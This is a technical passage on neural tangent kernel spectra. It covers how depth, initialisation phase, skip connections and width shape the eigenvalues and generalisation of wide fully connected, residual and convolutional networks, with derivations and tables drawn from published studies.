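A residual network adds the output of each block of layers to the block's input, instead of replacing the input. Belfer, Geifman and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Analysis of the Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Residual Networks*, proved that fully connected ReLU networks of this kind have the same k^(−d) decay and the same function space as ordinary ones. The architecture does change the constant, through the weight ρ that multiplies each block's output before the addition. With L blocks and both kernels scaled to 1 at identical inputs, the corner is

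(1 + ρ²L)/(1 + ρ²)

times as sharp as in the two-layer kernel. For ten blocks this factor is 5.5 if ρ = 1, 1.8 if ρ = 1/√10 and 1.09 if ρ = 1/10. An ordinary network with ten hidden layers has a factor of 10.

A small ρ therefore keeps a deep network's kernel close to that of a two-layer network, including its weakness at odd frequencies. Without biases, if ρ shrinks faster than 1/√L, the eigenvalues at odd frequencies above 1 tend to zero as L grows. Biases prevent this. In 2021, Belfer and colleagues ran classification tests on small tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, and found that very sharply peaked kernels did worse than flatter ones. The exponent alone can't explain this difference, because all of these kernels share the same one.

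Convolution changes the eigenfunctions as well as the eigenvalues. *On the Spectral Bias of Convolutional Neural Tangent and Gaussian Process Kernels* (Geifman, Galun and colleagues, 2022) analyses ReLU networks whose inputs have several normalised channels at each pixel. When the inputs are evenly distributed, the eigenfunctions are products of spherical harmonics, one for each pixel's channels. The eigenvalues still decay polynomially, but each eigenfunction has a separate frequency at every pixel, and the bounds on its eigenvalue depend on how the network combines features from layer to layer. Two targets with the same total frequency can therefore differ in difficulty if one depends on a few neighbouring pixels and the other on pixels scattered across the image. For a convolutional network, one has to expand the target in the new eigenfunctions before comparing exponents with those of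 a fully connected network.

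## Choosing depth for the complexity of the target

In 2019, Yang and Salman found that a target has a best depth, that this depth increases with the target's complexity, and that networks deeper than this do worse. This is compatible with the fact that adding ReLU layers to a wide network doesn't change the decay exponent. The exponent describes eigenvalues far down the spectrum, and with high-dimensional inputs, realistic datasets are too small to reach them.

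### How many degrees a dataset can reach

On a sphere or a Boolean cube, degree k has about dᵏ/k! modes when the input dimension d is large. A sample of 10,000 evenly spread inputs can resolve at most 10,000 modes, enough to cover every mode up to the following degrees.

| Inputs | Highest degree covered |
|---|---|
| Circle | 4,999 |
| Sphere in 3 dimensions | 99 |
| Sphere in 10 dimensions | 6 |
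| Boolean cube in 128 dimensions | 2 |
| Sphere in 3,072 dimensions | 1 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and in that many dimensions there are about 4.7 million modes of degree 2 alone. *Optimal Rate of Kernel Regression in Large Dimensions* (2023) cites a proof for the sphere that if n grows like d^γ, where γ is not a whole number, the error of kernel ridge regression tends to zero only for polynomials of degree at most γ. In such cases, how the kernel divides its strength among the first few degrees matters much more than the decay exponent.

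### Fractional variance

Yang and Salman measure this division with the degree-k fractional variance,

(d choose k) λₖ / Σⱼ (d choose j) λⱼ,

which is the share of the sum of all eigenvalues that belongs to degree k. It is also the expected share of degree k in the variance of a random function drawn from a Gaussian process with this kernel. Their heuristic is that a polynomial of degree k should be easiest to learn with the kernel that gives degree k the largest share.

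When d is large, the share has a simple limit. Write the kernel as a power series in the cosine u between two inputs, b₀ + b₁u + b₂u² + …. The share of degree k then tends to bₖ divided by the sum of all the coefficients. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, the series is

1/π + u + 3u²/2π + 5u⁴/24π + …,

and the coefficients sum to 2, so half of the variance is in degree 1. Applying the layer-by-layer recursion to the series gives the shares for deeper networks, in percent:

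| Hidden layers | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 | Above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 0 | 3.3 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 22.9 | 31.9 | 20.5 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 26.5 | 22.8 | 16.6 | 7.5 | 4.7 | 21.8 |
| 4 | 28.6 | 17.4 | 13.6 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 27.8 |
| 5 | 29.9 | 13.9 | 11.4 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 32.8 |
| 10 | 31.6 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 47.8 |

Degrees 1 and 2 have their largest shares of the variance with one hidden layer, degree 3 with three or four, and degree 4 with four or five. Each new layer moves variance from the low degrees to the constant function and to higher degrees. The share of degree 3 therefore rises at first, then falls when it loses more variance than it gains. With very many layers, the constant function has a quarter of the variance, and the share of every other fixed degree tends to zero.

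The growth of the constant term also appears in measurements. In 2022, *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion* compared networks of depth 2 and 5 and found that the largest eigenvalue stood out more in the deeper ones.

### The best depth across many kernels

Yang and Salman computed these shares exactly on the 128-dimensional Boolean cube, for degrees 0 to 8 and for 1 to 128 hidden layers. They used ReLU and erf activations, and varied the initial variance of the biases and, for erf, of the weights. For each degree, they recorded the depth that gave the largest share across all combinations of the other settings. For ReLU, this depth rose steadily with the degree. The maximum also became flatter at higher degrees, so depths a few layers from the best gave nearly as large a share.

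Biases generally reduced the ReLU shares because they add to the constant function, but a network with one hidden layer still needs biases to learn degree 3.

The effect of depth was much stronger for erf. An erf network without biases is an odd function of its input, so all its even degrees have eigenvalue zero, and the best depth rises with degree only when odd and even degrees are compared separately. Large initial weights strengthen the effect of depth. On a 7-dimensional cube, an erf network with 32 layers and weight variance 4 had equal eigenvalues at all odd degrees when only its output layer was trained, so its kernel did not favour simple odd functions over complicated ones.

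However, depth cannot reverse the order of learning. Yang and Salman proved that on the Boolean cube the eigenvalues never increase from one even degree to the next, or from one odd degree to the next. A single degree-3 mode is therefore never learned faster than a single degree-1 mode, whatever the depth or activation. Degree 3 can still have a large total share because it has so many modes.

### Tests on trained networks

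To test the heuristic, Yang and Salman trained ReLU networks of width 1,000, with up to ten hidden layers, on random polynomials in 128 variables. Each polynomial was a sum of ten monomials of the same degree, between 0 and 3. Each network trained for 100,000 steps, with 1,000 new examples per step. The depth with the lowest validation loss rose with the degree, and loss increased as networks got shallower or deeper than that. The trend was the same for inputs drawn from a sphere and from a Gaussian distribution.

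This evidence is weaker than it looks because the depth comparison trained only the output layer, according to the paper's appendix. About a thousand output weights cannot fit 8,128 independent degree-2 modes. On average, they can capture at most 12% of a random degree-2 target and 0.3% of a degree-3 target. The degree-3 comparison was therefore between networks that all left almost the whole target unlearned, whatever their depth.

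For MNIST and CIFAR-10, where polynomial degree is harder to define, they tested only whether a best depth exists. They trained ReLU networks with zero to ten hidden layers until convergence, with ten random starts each, and recorded the lowest test error reached during training. The best depth was about five hidden layers when they trained every layer and one when they trained only the output layer. On both datasets, performance declined steadily at depths further from the best one.

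The infinite-width kernel probably does not explain why a depth of five was best. In Bietti and Bach's 2020 kernel regressions on MNIST, accuracy varied by less than 0.1 percentage points between one and four hidden layers. Depth could affect finite networks differently because their kernels can change during training and their hidden layers contain random errors. Bietti and Bach saw signs that random errors matter when they fitted a smooth function with a limited number of random ReLU features. One layer of features did better than two, although it had fewer weights. These errors may explain why a single hidden layer was best when only the output layer was trained.

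### Training every layer or only the last

If training changes only the output weights, the kernel is the random-feature kernel. With one hidden layer of ReLU units, training the hidden weights as well multiplies the coefficient of uᵏ by k + 1 and doubles the sum of all coefficients, so degree k's share of the total is multiplied by (k + 1)/2. The share halves for constants, stays the same for degree 1, and grows to 1.5 times its size for degree 2 and 2.5 times for degree 4.

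Yang and Salman found the same pattern across most of their settings, and the NTK's advantage became more common as the degree rose. They then trained networks with one to five hidden layers on polynomials of degree 0 to 6. Training every layer gave lower losses for the more complex targets, and training only the last layer was meaningfully better only when the target was constant. With erf, training only the last layer never gave a lower loss than training every layer, even in cases where the shares favoured it.

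Some of this advantage must come from the number of trainable weights. At width 1,000, a network with one hidden layer and 128 inputs has 128,000 hidden weights but only about 1,000 output weights. Infinite-width kernels avoid this imbalance, and in Bietti and Bach's tests, the random-feature kernels were slightly more accurate than the NTK on both image datasets. Training only the last layer is therefore reasonable for a simple target if the network is very wide. At ordinary widths, the shortage of trainable weights usually matters more than the shape of the spectrum.

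### Why a large share does not guarantee a low error

Yang and Salman call fractional variance a rough indicator. In their experiments, a larger fractional variance usually came with a lower validation loss, but the relationship changed with the degree and with which layers were trained.

The test-error formula of Canatar and colleagues suggests one reason when data are limited. Suppose that n is α times the number of degree-k modes and that d is large. The kernel has then learned the lower degrees, and the higher ones have eigenvalues far below the threshold c. The equation for the threshold reduces to

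1/(1 + x) + τ/x = α,

where x = c/λₖ, and τ is the total share of all degrees above k divided by the share of degree k. The higher degrees contribute to this equation exactly as a ridge would. *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020) reaches a similar description, in which the infinite-width kernel acts as a low-degree polynomial kernel with added regularisation and a small amount of noise.

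Depth increases this hidden ridge because it moves variance to degrees that the data cannot resolve. The next table shows the test error given by the formula, as a share of the target's variance. The targets are noise-free and have a single degree, the networks have no biases, and there are twice as many examples as modes of that degree.

| Hidden layers | Degree-2 target | Degree-3 target |
|---|---|---|
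| 1 | 9% | not learned |
| 2 | 24% | 45% |
| 3 | 35% | 48% |
| 10 | 71% | 75% |

Two hidden layers do slightly better than three on the degree-3 target, although three give that degree a larger share. One hidden layer with trained biases can also learn this target, but its error is 62%.

Some regularisation helps if the labels are noisy or the target has components above degree k, because unlearned components act as noise. The error is lowest when τ equals the sum of the noise variance and the target's variance above degree k, divided by the target's variance at degree k. A deeper network can therefore do better on a rough or noisy target even when the sample is too small to learn the rough part. An explicit ridge or early stopping can provide the same regularisation, and both are easier to adjust than depth.

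If training steps are scarce and data is plentiful, the relevant ratio is instead the share of degree k divided by the share of degree 0. In high dimensions, the constant function (degree 0) usually has the largest ReLU eigenvalue and so limits the learning rate. At the highest stable rate, the network therefore learns degree k at a speed proportional to this ratio. For degree 3, the ratio is 0.27 with two hidden layers, 0.28 with three, 0.26 with four and 0.14 with ten.

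### How this fits with an unchanged exponent

Both results about depth appear in the power series. Bietti and Bach showed that the coefficient of uᵏ for the ReLU NTK falls as k^(−3/2) at large k, whatever the depth. As with the eigenvalues, depth increases only the constant in front of this power. If the kernel is scaled so that its coefficients add up to 1, the sum of the early coefficients must shrink as this constant grows, so depth changes the first few degrees a great deal.

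The number of layers also determines roughly where the tail begins. On a sphere, the normalised kernel of an L-layer network falls by about (L − 1)θ/2π at small angles θ. It cannot fall by more than its full height, so its corner occupies angles up to roughly 2π/L, and the power law starts at frequencies around L. The tail result applies if the data can resolve frequencies far above L. With 10,000 points on the ordinary sphere and five layers, most of the modes that the data can resolve follow the k⁻³ law. Doubling the depth then makes the network learn high frequencies about twice as fast at best, while learning slows by a factor of eight each time the frequency doubles.

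If there are only enough data to learn degrees below L, fractional variance and τ are better guides than the exponent. On the 128-dimensional cube, even a million examples are only enough for degrees up to 3. Intermediate cases, such as ten dimensions and a few thousand examples, require the actual eigenvalues.

On real images, degree and eigenvalue no longer rank the modes in the same order. In the approximation of Karkada and colleagues, the eigenvalue of a degree-k polynomial is a coefficient for that degree, multiplied by the variances of the k input directions that it combines. A product of two strong directions can therefore have a larger eigenvalue than a single weak one. Depth enters only through the coefficients, so it speeds up or slows down all polynomials of one degree by the same factor. The relevant dimension is also smaller than the pixel count. One estimate is

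(Σγᵢ)²/Σγᵢ²,

where the γᵢ are the eigenvalues of the input covariance. The approximation works best when this number is large, and it was less accurate on MNIST and on tabular data than on CIFAR images.

### Depth in other networks

More recent work suggests that the best depth is small only for plain fully connected networks. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) finds that depth does shape the tail of the spectrum for convolutional kernels. Deep convolutional kernels approach the best possible error when the target depends on a few adjacent inputs, because their spectrum adapts to how local the target is.

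*A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) argues that the best depth for normalised residual networks is close to the greatest depth the compute budget allows. Each extra layer helps less as the network approaches that depth, and whether any remaining gain appears then depends on width. The argument is theoretical and applies to networks whose features can change, so it does not contradict the kernel results.

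Feature learning also reduces the extra training time that high-degree polynomials need. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks in this regime and found that training time grew like 1/√λ, where λ is the predicted eigenvalue, compared with 1/λ for a fixed kernel. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore takes about 10 times as long to learn, instead of 100 times. They did not compare depths, so the experiment doesn't show which depth is best for such networks.

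### A rule for choosing depth

For a wide, fully connected ReLU network in the lazy regime, the choice of depth starts from the highest polynomial degree the network can learn from n samples, which is the largest k for which dᵏ/k! is below n. On real data, d should be the effective dimension given above.

The next step is to measure how much of the target lies in each degree. Karkada and colleagues rotate the inputs to their principal directions, scale each direction to variance 1 and evaluate Hermite polynomials on the sample. They then orthogonalize these polynomials one at a time, in order of increasing degree, and project the labels onto them. Orthogonalizing avoids counting the same variance more than once when the polynomials overlap on non-Gaussian data.

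The depth then depends on the highest reachable degree that holds a substantial part of the target. The table applies when there is little noise and the target has both odd and even degrees.

| Highest important degree | Few examples | Many examples, few steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 hidden layer, with biases | 1 hidden layer, with biases |
| 3 or 4 | 2 hidden layers | 3 hidden layers |

Components above the reachable degree do not justify adding layers, since no fully connected kernel can learn them from that sample. A target composed of many simple steps does not justify it either. For the sawtooth of Ganguli and Constantinescu, the resources needed to learn it grow exponentially with the number of steps, and a deeper kernel reduces them only by a constant factor.

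## When a network is too deep: initialisation and the condition number

Too much depth can also harm a network in ways that depend little on the target. Beyond a certain number of layers, a network either trains extremely slowly or fits its training set but barely generalises to other inputs. The variances of the initial weights and biases determine which of these happens and at what depth.

### Ordered, critical and chaotic networks

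Multiply all the initial weights by a factor w, so that w² measures their variance. The recursion from the first section becomes

Σ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = w² E[σ(u)σ(v)] + β²

Θ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Θ⁽ˡ⁾ · w² E[σ′(u)σ′(v)] + Σ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾.

Take two nearly identical inputs, scaled so that the values in every layer have the same variance q. Each layer then multiplies the squared difference between them by

χ = w² E[σ′(u)²].

In the **ordered phase**, χ is below 1, and differences between inputs shrink from layer to layer until all inputs give the same output. In the **chaotic phase**, χ is above 1, and small differences grow until any two inputs have the same fixed correlation below 1. A **critical** network, or one at the edge of chaos, has χ = 1. χ also multiplies the mean squared gradient as it passes back through each layer, so gradients vanish with depth in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase.

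For ReLU, χ = w²/2, so a network without biases is critical when w² = 2, a choice known as He initialisation. ReLU without biases is a special case because changing w multiplies every entry of its kernel by the same number, so the kernel is always the critical one up to an overall factor.

### Eigenvalues as functions of depth

In a very deep network, nearly all pairs of distinct inputs have the same kernel value. If the diagonal entries are p and the others are a fraction r of p, then Θ/n has just two distinct eigenvalues. The largest is p[1 + (n − 1)r]/n, and its eigenvector is constant across the training set. The other n − 1 eigenvalues, the bulk, all equal p(1 − r)/n. The condition number is therefore

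1 + nr/(1 − r).

*Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2020) works out how these quantities change with the number of layers L. The table gives its results for fully connected networks, using the eigenvalues of Θ/n. The last row describes the average prediction of a fully trained network on new inputs when the training labels have mean zero.

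| | Ordered | Critical, tanh or erf | Critical, ReLU | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | tends to q/(1 − χ) | (n + 2)qL/3n | (n + 3)L/4n | grows like χᴸ/n |
| Bulk eigenvalue | shrinks like Lχᴸ/n | 2qL/3n | 3L/4n | grows like χᴸ/n |
| Condition number | grows like nχ⁻ᴸ/L | tends to (n + 2)/2 | tends to (n + 3)/3 | tends to 1 |
| Prediction on new inputs | tends to a limit that depends on the data | shrinks like 1/L | shrinks like 1/L | shrinks like L(χ′/χ)ᴸ |

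The ReLU column assumes q = 1. In the last column, χ′ is the value of w²E[σ′(u)σ′(v)] for two different inputs once their correlation has settled, and it is below 1. (Depth also changes the highest stable learning rate, which has to fall exponentially with L in the chaotic phase.)

In the ordered phase r tends to 1, so the bulk eigenvalues vanish and training time grows exponentially with depth. The network would still make sensible predictions if it were trained to the end. The kernel is a constant plus a small data-dependent part of size Lχᴸ. Labels with mean zero cancel the constant. The prediction contains the kernel between new inputs and training inputs multiplied by the inverse of the kernel on the training set, so the factor Lχᴸ cancels too.

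### The critical case in numbers

The limits of one third and one quarter come from the recursion. At χ = 1 the diagonal grows by q with each layer, so p = qL. For two different inputs, the factor w²E[σ′(u)σ′(v)] is slightly below 1, because their correlation has not quite reached 1. With tanh or erf, the gap in correlation shrinks like 1/L and the factor is about 1 − 2/L. If the off-diagonal entry is rqL, adding a layer requires

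rq(L + 1) = (1 − 2/L) · rqL + q,

which gives r = 1 − 2r, or r = 1/3. With ReLU, the gap shrinks like 1/L² but the factor depends on its square root. The factor is 1 − 3/L, so r = 1/4.

For 1,000 training points, the condition number is 1 + 1,000/2 = 501 with tanh or erf and 1 + 1,000/3 ≈ 334 with ReLU. At η = 1/λ₁, shrinking the bulk error tenfold takes about 1,150 steps with tanh or erf and about 770 with ReLU, however many layers the network has.

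Ordinary networks are not close to these limits. For perpendicular inputs and ReLU without biases, r equals the degree-0 share in the previous section's table of fractional variance. That share is still rising at ten hidden layers and falls slowly towards 0.25 only at greater depths.

An erf network shows all three phases at practical depths. With q = 0.5, the settings w² = 1 and β² = 0.167 give χ = 0.74, w² = 1.36 and β² = 0.047 give χ = 1, and w² = 1.5 without biases gives χ = 1.10. Suppose 1,000 training inputs have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 in the first layer, and a new input has a correlation of 0.9 with one of them, its neighbour, and 0.5 with the rest. If the labels have mean zero, the trained network's average prediction for the new input is a fixed share of the neighbour's label. The recursion gives the condition number and, after the semicolon, that share.

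| Layers | Ordered | Critical | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,600; 75% | 860; 72% | 580; 71% |
| 10 | 7,800; 74% | 750; 65% | 310; 59% |
| 20 | 86,000; 75% | 650; 54% | 95; 32% |

At 40 layers, the ordered network's condition number is about 19 million. The three initialisation settings differ by only 50% in weight variance, and at five layers the choice among them hardly affects the predictions.

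### Why good conditioning can come with useless predictions

A condition number of 1 means that all the kernel's eigenvalues are equal, so every mode trains equally fast. But the kernel then has no spectral bias towards smooth patterns, and a random labelling is as easy to fit as a sensible one.

The matrix entries lead to the same conclusion. When r is close to 0, a training step on one input hardly changes the output on any other, so the network can memorise each label separately and the labels have no influence on its predictions for new inputs. Xiao and colleagues compare the two phases with a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/h). In the ordered phase, the network behaves like a kernel whose bandwidth h doubles with every layer, until all inputs look alike. In the chaotic phase, the bandwidth instead shrinks like 1/L, until each training point affects only its immediate surroundings.

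In 2020 they tested this on CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks of finite width. They trained on 1,000 images at 400 combinations of depth and weight variance, using a tenth of the theoretical maximum learning rate. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached perfect training accuracy but only about 10% test accuracy, which is chance for ten classes. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell with depth, but the networks that could train also generalised. The depth limits lay near the predicted scales, which are 1/ln(1/χ) layers for training in the ordered phase and 1/ln(χ/χ′) layers for generalisation in the chaotic phase. For the erf networks above, these scales are 3.2 and 7.0 layers.

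The convolutional networks in that test flattened their last layer into a vector. At large depth their kernel is almost that of a fully connected network, because differences between positions shrink from layer to layer. Averaging over d positions instead (average pooling) multiplies the condition number by about d in the ordered and critical cases. With 12 images of 6 × 6 positions, the condition number in the critical case approaches 217 with depth instead of 7, which matched exact kernel calculations. Pooling therefore reduces the maximum depth at which ordered networks can train, and it slightly increases the maximum depth at which chaotic ones generalise. In kernel regression on CIFAR-10, the flattened version was far more accurate than the pooled one in a strip of the ordered phase.

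In *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020) tested the ordered and chaotic phases in fully connected tanh and ReLU networks of width 256, trained on 128 MNIST digits. By 20 layers, most ordered networks could not reach a low training loss. This somewhat overstates the problem, because every network used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which had to be low enough for the chaotic ones. The chaotic networks trained, but the kernels of the deep ones varied a lot between random initialisations and changed substantially during training. The infinite-width theory therefore explains why deep ordered networks train slowly, but it predicts poorly what deep chaotic networks of ordinary width learn.

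### The infinite-depth limit and a reply

Critical initialisation slows the decline but does not prevent it. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau proved in *The Curse of Depth in Kernel Regime* (2021) that away from the edge of chaos, the kernel approaches a limit without useful information exponentially fast in L. On the edge, where initialisation is critical, the kernel divided by L approaches its limit at a rate of exactly log(L)/L. For inputs on a sphere, this limit is a constant for all pairs of distinct inputs, plus a spike where the two inputs coincide. The constant contributes only the constant mode. The spike lets the network memorise n points but contributes nothing to any eigenfunction on the whole sphere, so the eigenvalue of every non-constant harmonic tends to zero. As depth grows, the decay exponent stays the same, but the power law starts at ever higher frequencies.

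They also compared fixed-kernel training with ordinary stochastic gradient descent on CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracy in percent for critical initialisation.

| Layers | Tanh, fully connected: fixed kernel | Ordinary training | ReLU, convolutional: fixed kernel | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48.32 | 56.13 | 49.11 | 60.23 |
| 30 | 48.40 | 57.39 | 48.42 | 75.39 |
| 300 | failed | 58.25 | failed | 76.25 |

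A depth of 30 layers barely hurt the fixed kernel's performance. At 300 layers the kernel failed but ordinary training still worked, so networks that deep must be learning in a way that their initial kernel does not describe. Depth did hurt ordinary training for one critical network, the fully connected ReLU network, whose accuracy fell from 56% at 30 layers to 30% at 300.

St-Arnaud and colleagues object that letting depth go to infinity on a fixed dataset is the wrong limit. They study infinitely wide ReLU networks with inputs on a sphere, and let the depth and the stopping time depend on the number of examples n. As n grows, some inputs come very close together and the smallest eigenvalue λₙ tends to zero. Stopping after far fewer than 1/(ηλₙ) steps keeps the predictions from becoming unstable. They also prove that the predictor still distinguishes new inputs if L is at most of order

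1/√(1 − c),

where c is the correlation, after one layer, of the closest pair of training inputs.

The recursion explains this bound. For ReLU, 1/√(1 − c) grows by about 0.15 per layer once c is near 1, so it takes roughly 6.7/√(1 − c) layers to double. Until then, the kernel still reflects how close the two inputs were. For a pair with an initial correlation of 0.999, this lasts about 200 layers.

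In practice, the depth this permits depends on the input dimension. For about a billion random points in 128 dimensions, St-Arnaud and colleagues calculate that 1/√(1 − c) is at most about 1.37, which suggests a limit of around nine layers. On a sphere in d dimensions, the bound grows with the number of examples n like n^(2/(d−1)), so doubling it in 128 dimensions would take about 10¹⁹ times as many examples. The argument therefore supports moderate depth but gives little reason to make a network much deeper as the dataset grows.

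The condition on c also concerns a single pair, so one near-duplicate in the training set satisfies it at large depth, even if most new inputs are far from every training point. Distinguishing new inputs is a much weaker property than having a low test error. The experiments, on random points and MNIST, measured the size of the prediction operator and the smallest eigenvalue but not accuracy.

The proof also assumes that width is far larger than depth and that the network has no biases. St-Arnaud and colleagues place its kernel in the ordered phase, but after normalisation the off-diagonal entries tend to one quarter, which is the critical value. They expect the result to extend to networks with biases. However, at their weight variance of 1, adding biases would make the network truly ordered, and the off-diagonal entries would tend to the same value as the diagonal entries, so the extension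 needs a separate argument.

### Critical networks without biases, and orthogonal weights

The limit of one third assumes that the variance q settles at a positive value. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, examine the one critical setting where it does not, which for tanh or sine is w² = 1 with no biases. There q falls like 1/L. The values in later layers gather near zero, where the activation is almost linear, so these layers barely change the angles between inputs. At infinite depth, the correlation of two outputs still depends on that of the inputs, and the NTK becomes proportional to the output correlation. This requires an activation whose second derivative is zero at the origin. Adding ½sin² to a sine activation breaks this condition, and in their experiment the correlations then collapsed whatever their initial value.

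Preserving correlations can limit what a network learns. For inputs of small norm, the output correlation nearly equals the input correlation, and a kernel proportional to the input correlation can learn only linear functions. Larger inputs make the relation nonlinear, but very large ones push most correlations towards zero. The input scale therefore needs tuning, much like depth.

Combette and colleagues also compare two ways of drawing the weights. Gaussian initialisation draws each weight independently, whereas **orthogonal initialisation** makes each weight matrix a random rotation times a constant. With infinite width and a fixed number of outputs, both are expected to keep the kernel's eigenvalues under control. In a network with L layers of finite width m, independent weights distort the angles slightly in every layer, and the relative error in a correlation grows like √(L/m). With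 orthogonal weights, the error stays near 1/√m at any depth. For 64 layers of width 512, these estimates are about 0.35 and 0.04, up to constant factors.

Their experiments with sine networks agree. They sent points on a torus (a ring-shaped surface) through networks of width 512. Gaussian weights distorted the shape increasingly with depth, and the correlation of each pair of points drifted like a random walk around the theoretical curve. Orthogonal weights largely preserved the shape. They also measured how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input, using 256 layers of width 256. The mean square of this response fell as 1/L with depth L for both kinds of weights. Its spread across directions also fell as 1/L with orthogonal weights. With Gaussian weights the spread fell only as 1/√L, so the response became much weaker in some directions than in others.

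Orthogonal weights do not change the phase, however, so w² and β² need to be chosen first, and software defaults can be poor choices. Combette and colleagues list the default of PyTorch, a widely used software library, as w² = 1/3 with small biases. This puts a sine network well inside the ordered phase, and each layer shrinks squared differences by a factor of at least three.

### What skip connections change

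Skip connections remove most of a residual network's dependence on initialisation. Hayou and colleagues proved that the normalised kernel of a fully connected ReLU residual network approaches its limit at the slow rate log(L)/L for every weight variance. In their 2021 experiments with ordered initialisation, all the plain networks failed at 30 layers under ordinary training, while the residual network reached 58.13% at 30 layers and 59.25% at 300.

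Xiao and colleagues found that adding skip connections to a ReLU network does not change the limit of its condition number, which is still n/3 + 1. In the residual network, all the kernel's entries and the gradients grow exponentially with depth. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer to a fixed size, removes this growth without changing the condition number. The growth may explain why the fixed residual kernel tested by Hayou and colleagues failed at 30 layers, although the plain critical kernels did not.

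Scaling down each block's output works better. In Xiao and colleagues' calculation, the kernel depends on depth only through the product ρ²L, where ρ is the weight on each block's output and L is the number of blocks. A hundred blocks with ρ = 0.1 and 10,000 blocks with ρ = 0.01 both give a product of 1. If ρ falls in proportion to 1/√L, the product stays constant and the kernel never approaches the uninformative limit. Belfer and colleagues found that it stays close to a shallow network's kernel, so the extra layers do no harm but add little.

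### Signs of excessive depth in a measured spectrum

The quickest check is the ratio r, the average off-diagonal entry of Θ divided by the average diagonal entry. A few hundred inputs are enough to estimate it, and it roughly equals the largest eigenvalue's share of the trace. Seleznova and Kutyniok use its inverse, which is close to 1 when the matrix is badly conditioned.

| | Too deep, ordered | Too deep, critical | Too deep, chaotic |
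|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio r | close to 1 | close to 1/3 (tanh, erf) or 1/4 (ReLU) for all pairs | close to 0 |
| Eigenvalues after the first | shrink by a factor of about χ per added layer | nearly equal | nearly equal, and close to the first |
| Trained network | training loss stalls | fits the training set, weak predictions elsewhere | fits the training set, chance accuracy elsewhere |
| Remedy | larger w², skip connections or fewer layers | fewer layers or smaller residual blocks | smaller w² or fewer layers |

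Another remedy in the ordered phase is to put a dropout layer, which switches off random units during training, just before the output. Xiao and colleagues found that this acts like adding to the kernel's diagonal and keeps the condition number finite at any depth.

A large first eigenvalue alone is weak evidence that a network is too deep, because uncentred images produce one at any depth. Computing the kernel at two or three depths on the same inputs is a safer test. If r rises towards 1 as layers are added, the network is in the ordered phase. If the eigenvalues after the first become flatter and the off-diagonal entries vary less from pair to pair, the kernel is losing the differences between inputs that generalisation depends on. The calculation needs 64-bit precision, because 32-bit rounding would erase the entire bulk of the spectrum of the 40-layer ordered network above.

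## Choosing width: how far a finite network's spectrum departs from the limit

Unlike the infinite-width kernel, the kernel of a finite-width network varies with the random initial weights, has a limited number of nonzero eigenvalues, and changes during training. The table gives the size of each effect for a critical ReLU network with L layers, width m and P parameters in the NTK parameterisation, when L is much smaller than m. A seed is the number a computer uses to generate one set of initial weights.

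| Effect | Size | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between seeds | about √(L/m) of a typical kernel entry | eigenvalues and eigenvectors scatter around the limit |
| Limited rank | at most P nonzero eigenvalues, or m if only the output weights train | a fixed kernel learns nothing beyond that number of modes |
| Movement during training | about 1/m at fixed depth | the initial spectrum stops predicting later steps |

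### Variation between seeds

The variation builds up layer by layer. In a ReLU network with He initialisation, each layer multiplies the squared length of its input by the average of 2 max(0, z)² over m units, where each z is a standard Gaussian variable. This factor has mean 1 and variance 5/m. After L layers, the product of these factors has mean square (1 + 5/m)ᴸ, or about e^(5L/m).

The diagonal entry Θ(x, x) is a sum of such products. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that

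E[Θ(x, x)²] / E[Θ(x, x)]² ≃ e^(5L/m),

where ≃ means equal up to constant factors that don't depend on depth or width. For ten layers, the right-hand side is 1.65 at width 100 and 1.05 at width 1,000. Because the constants are unknown, these figures show how the variation grows but not its actual size. The average of Θ(x, x) is the same at every width, so the diagonal entries scatter around the correct value.

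If the layers have different widths, the sum of 1/m over the hidden layers replaces L/m. A single narrow layer can dominate this sum. Nine layers of width 1,000 and one of width 50 give a sum of 0.029, almost three times the 0.01 for ten layers of width 1,000.

Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, found the exact ratio when depth and width grow together. In the chaotic phase, with s = L/m, it is

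(e^(5s)/2s) · [1 − (1 − e^(−4s))/4s].

In the ordered phase it tends to 1. The critical formula also depends on the input dimension and approaches the chaotic formula when the network is much wider than its input. The table evaluates the formulas, with the input dimension equal to the width in the critical case.

| Depth / width | Ordered | Critical | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
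| 0.1 | 1 | 1.26 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 23 | 56 |

For a critical network with ten layers, the standard deviation of Θ(x, x) is about 51% of its mean at width 100 and 15% at width 1,000. When the ratio of depth L to width m is small, the standard deviation is about 1.5√(L/m) times the mean, so halving it at a fixed depth requires quadrupling the width.

In their 2022 experiments, Seleznova and Kutyniok initialised each network 500 times at widths of 100, 200 and 500, and the measured ratios followed these formulas closely. The main exception was ordered networks near the critical point, whose ratio stayed visibly above 1. The off-diagonal entries varied only slightly more than the diagonal ones. In 2020, they had seen the same pattern in tanh networks, for which they had no formula.

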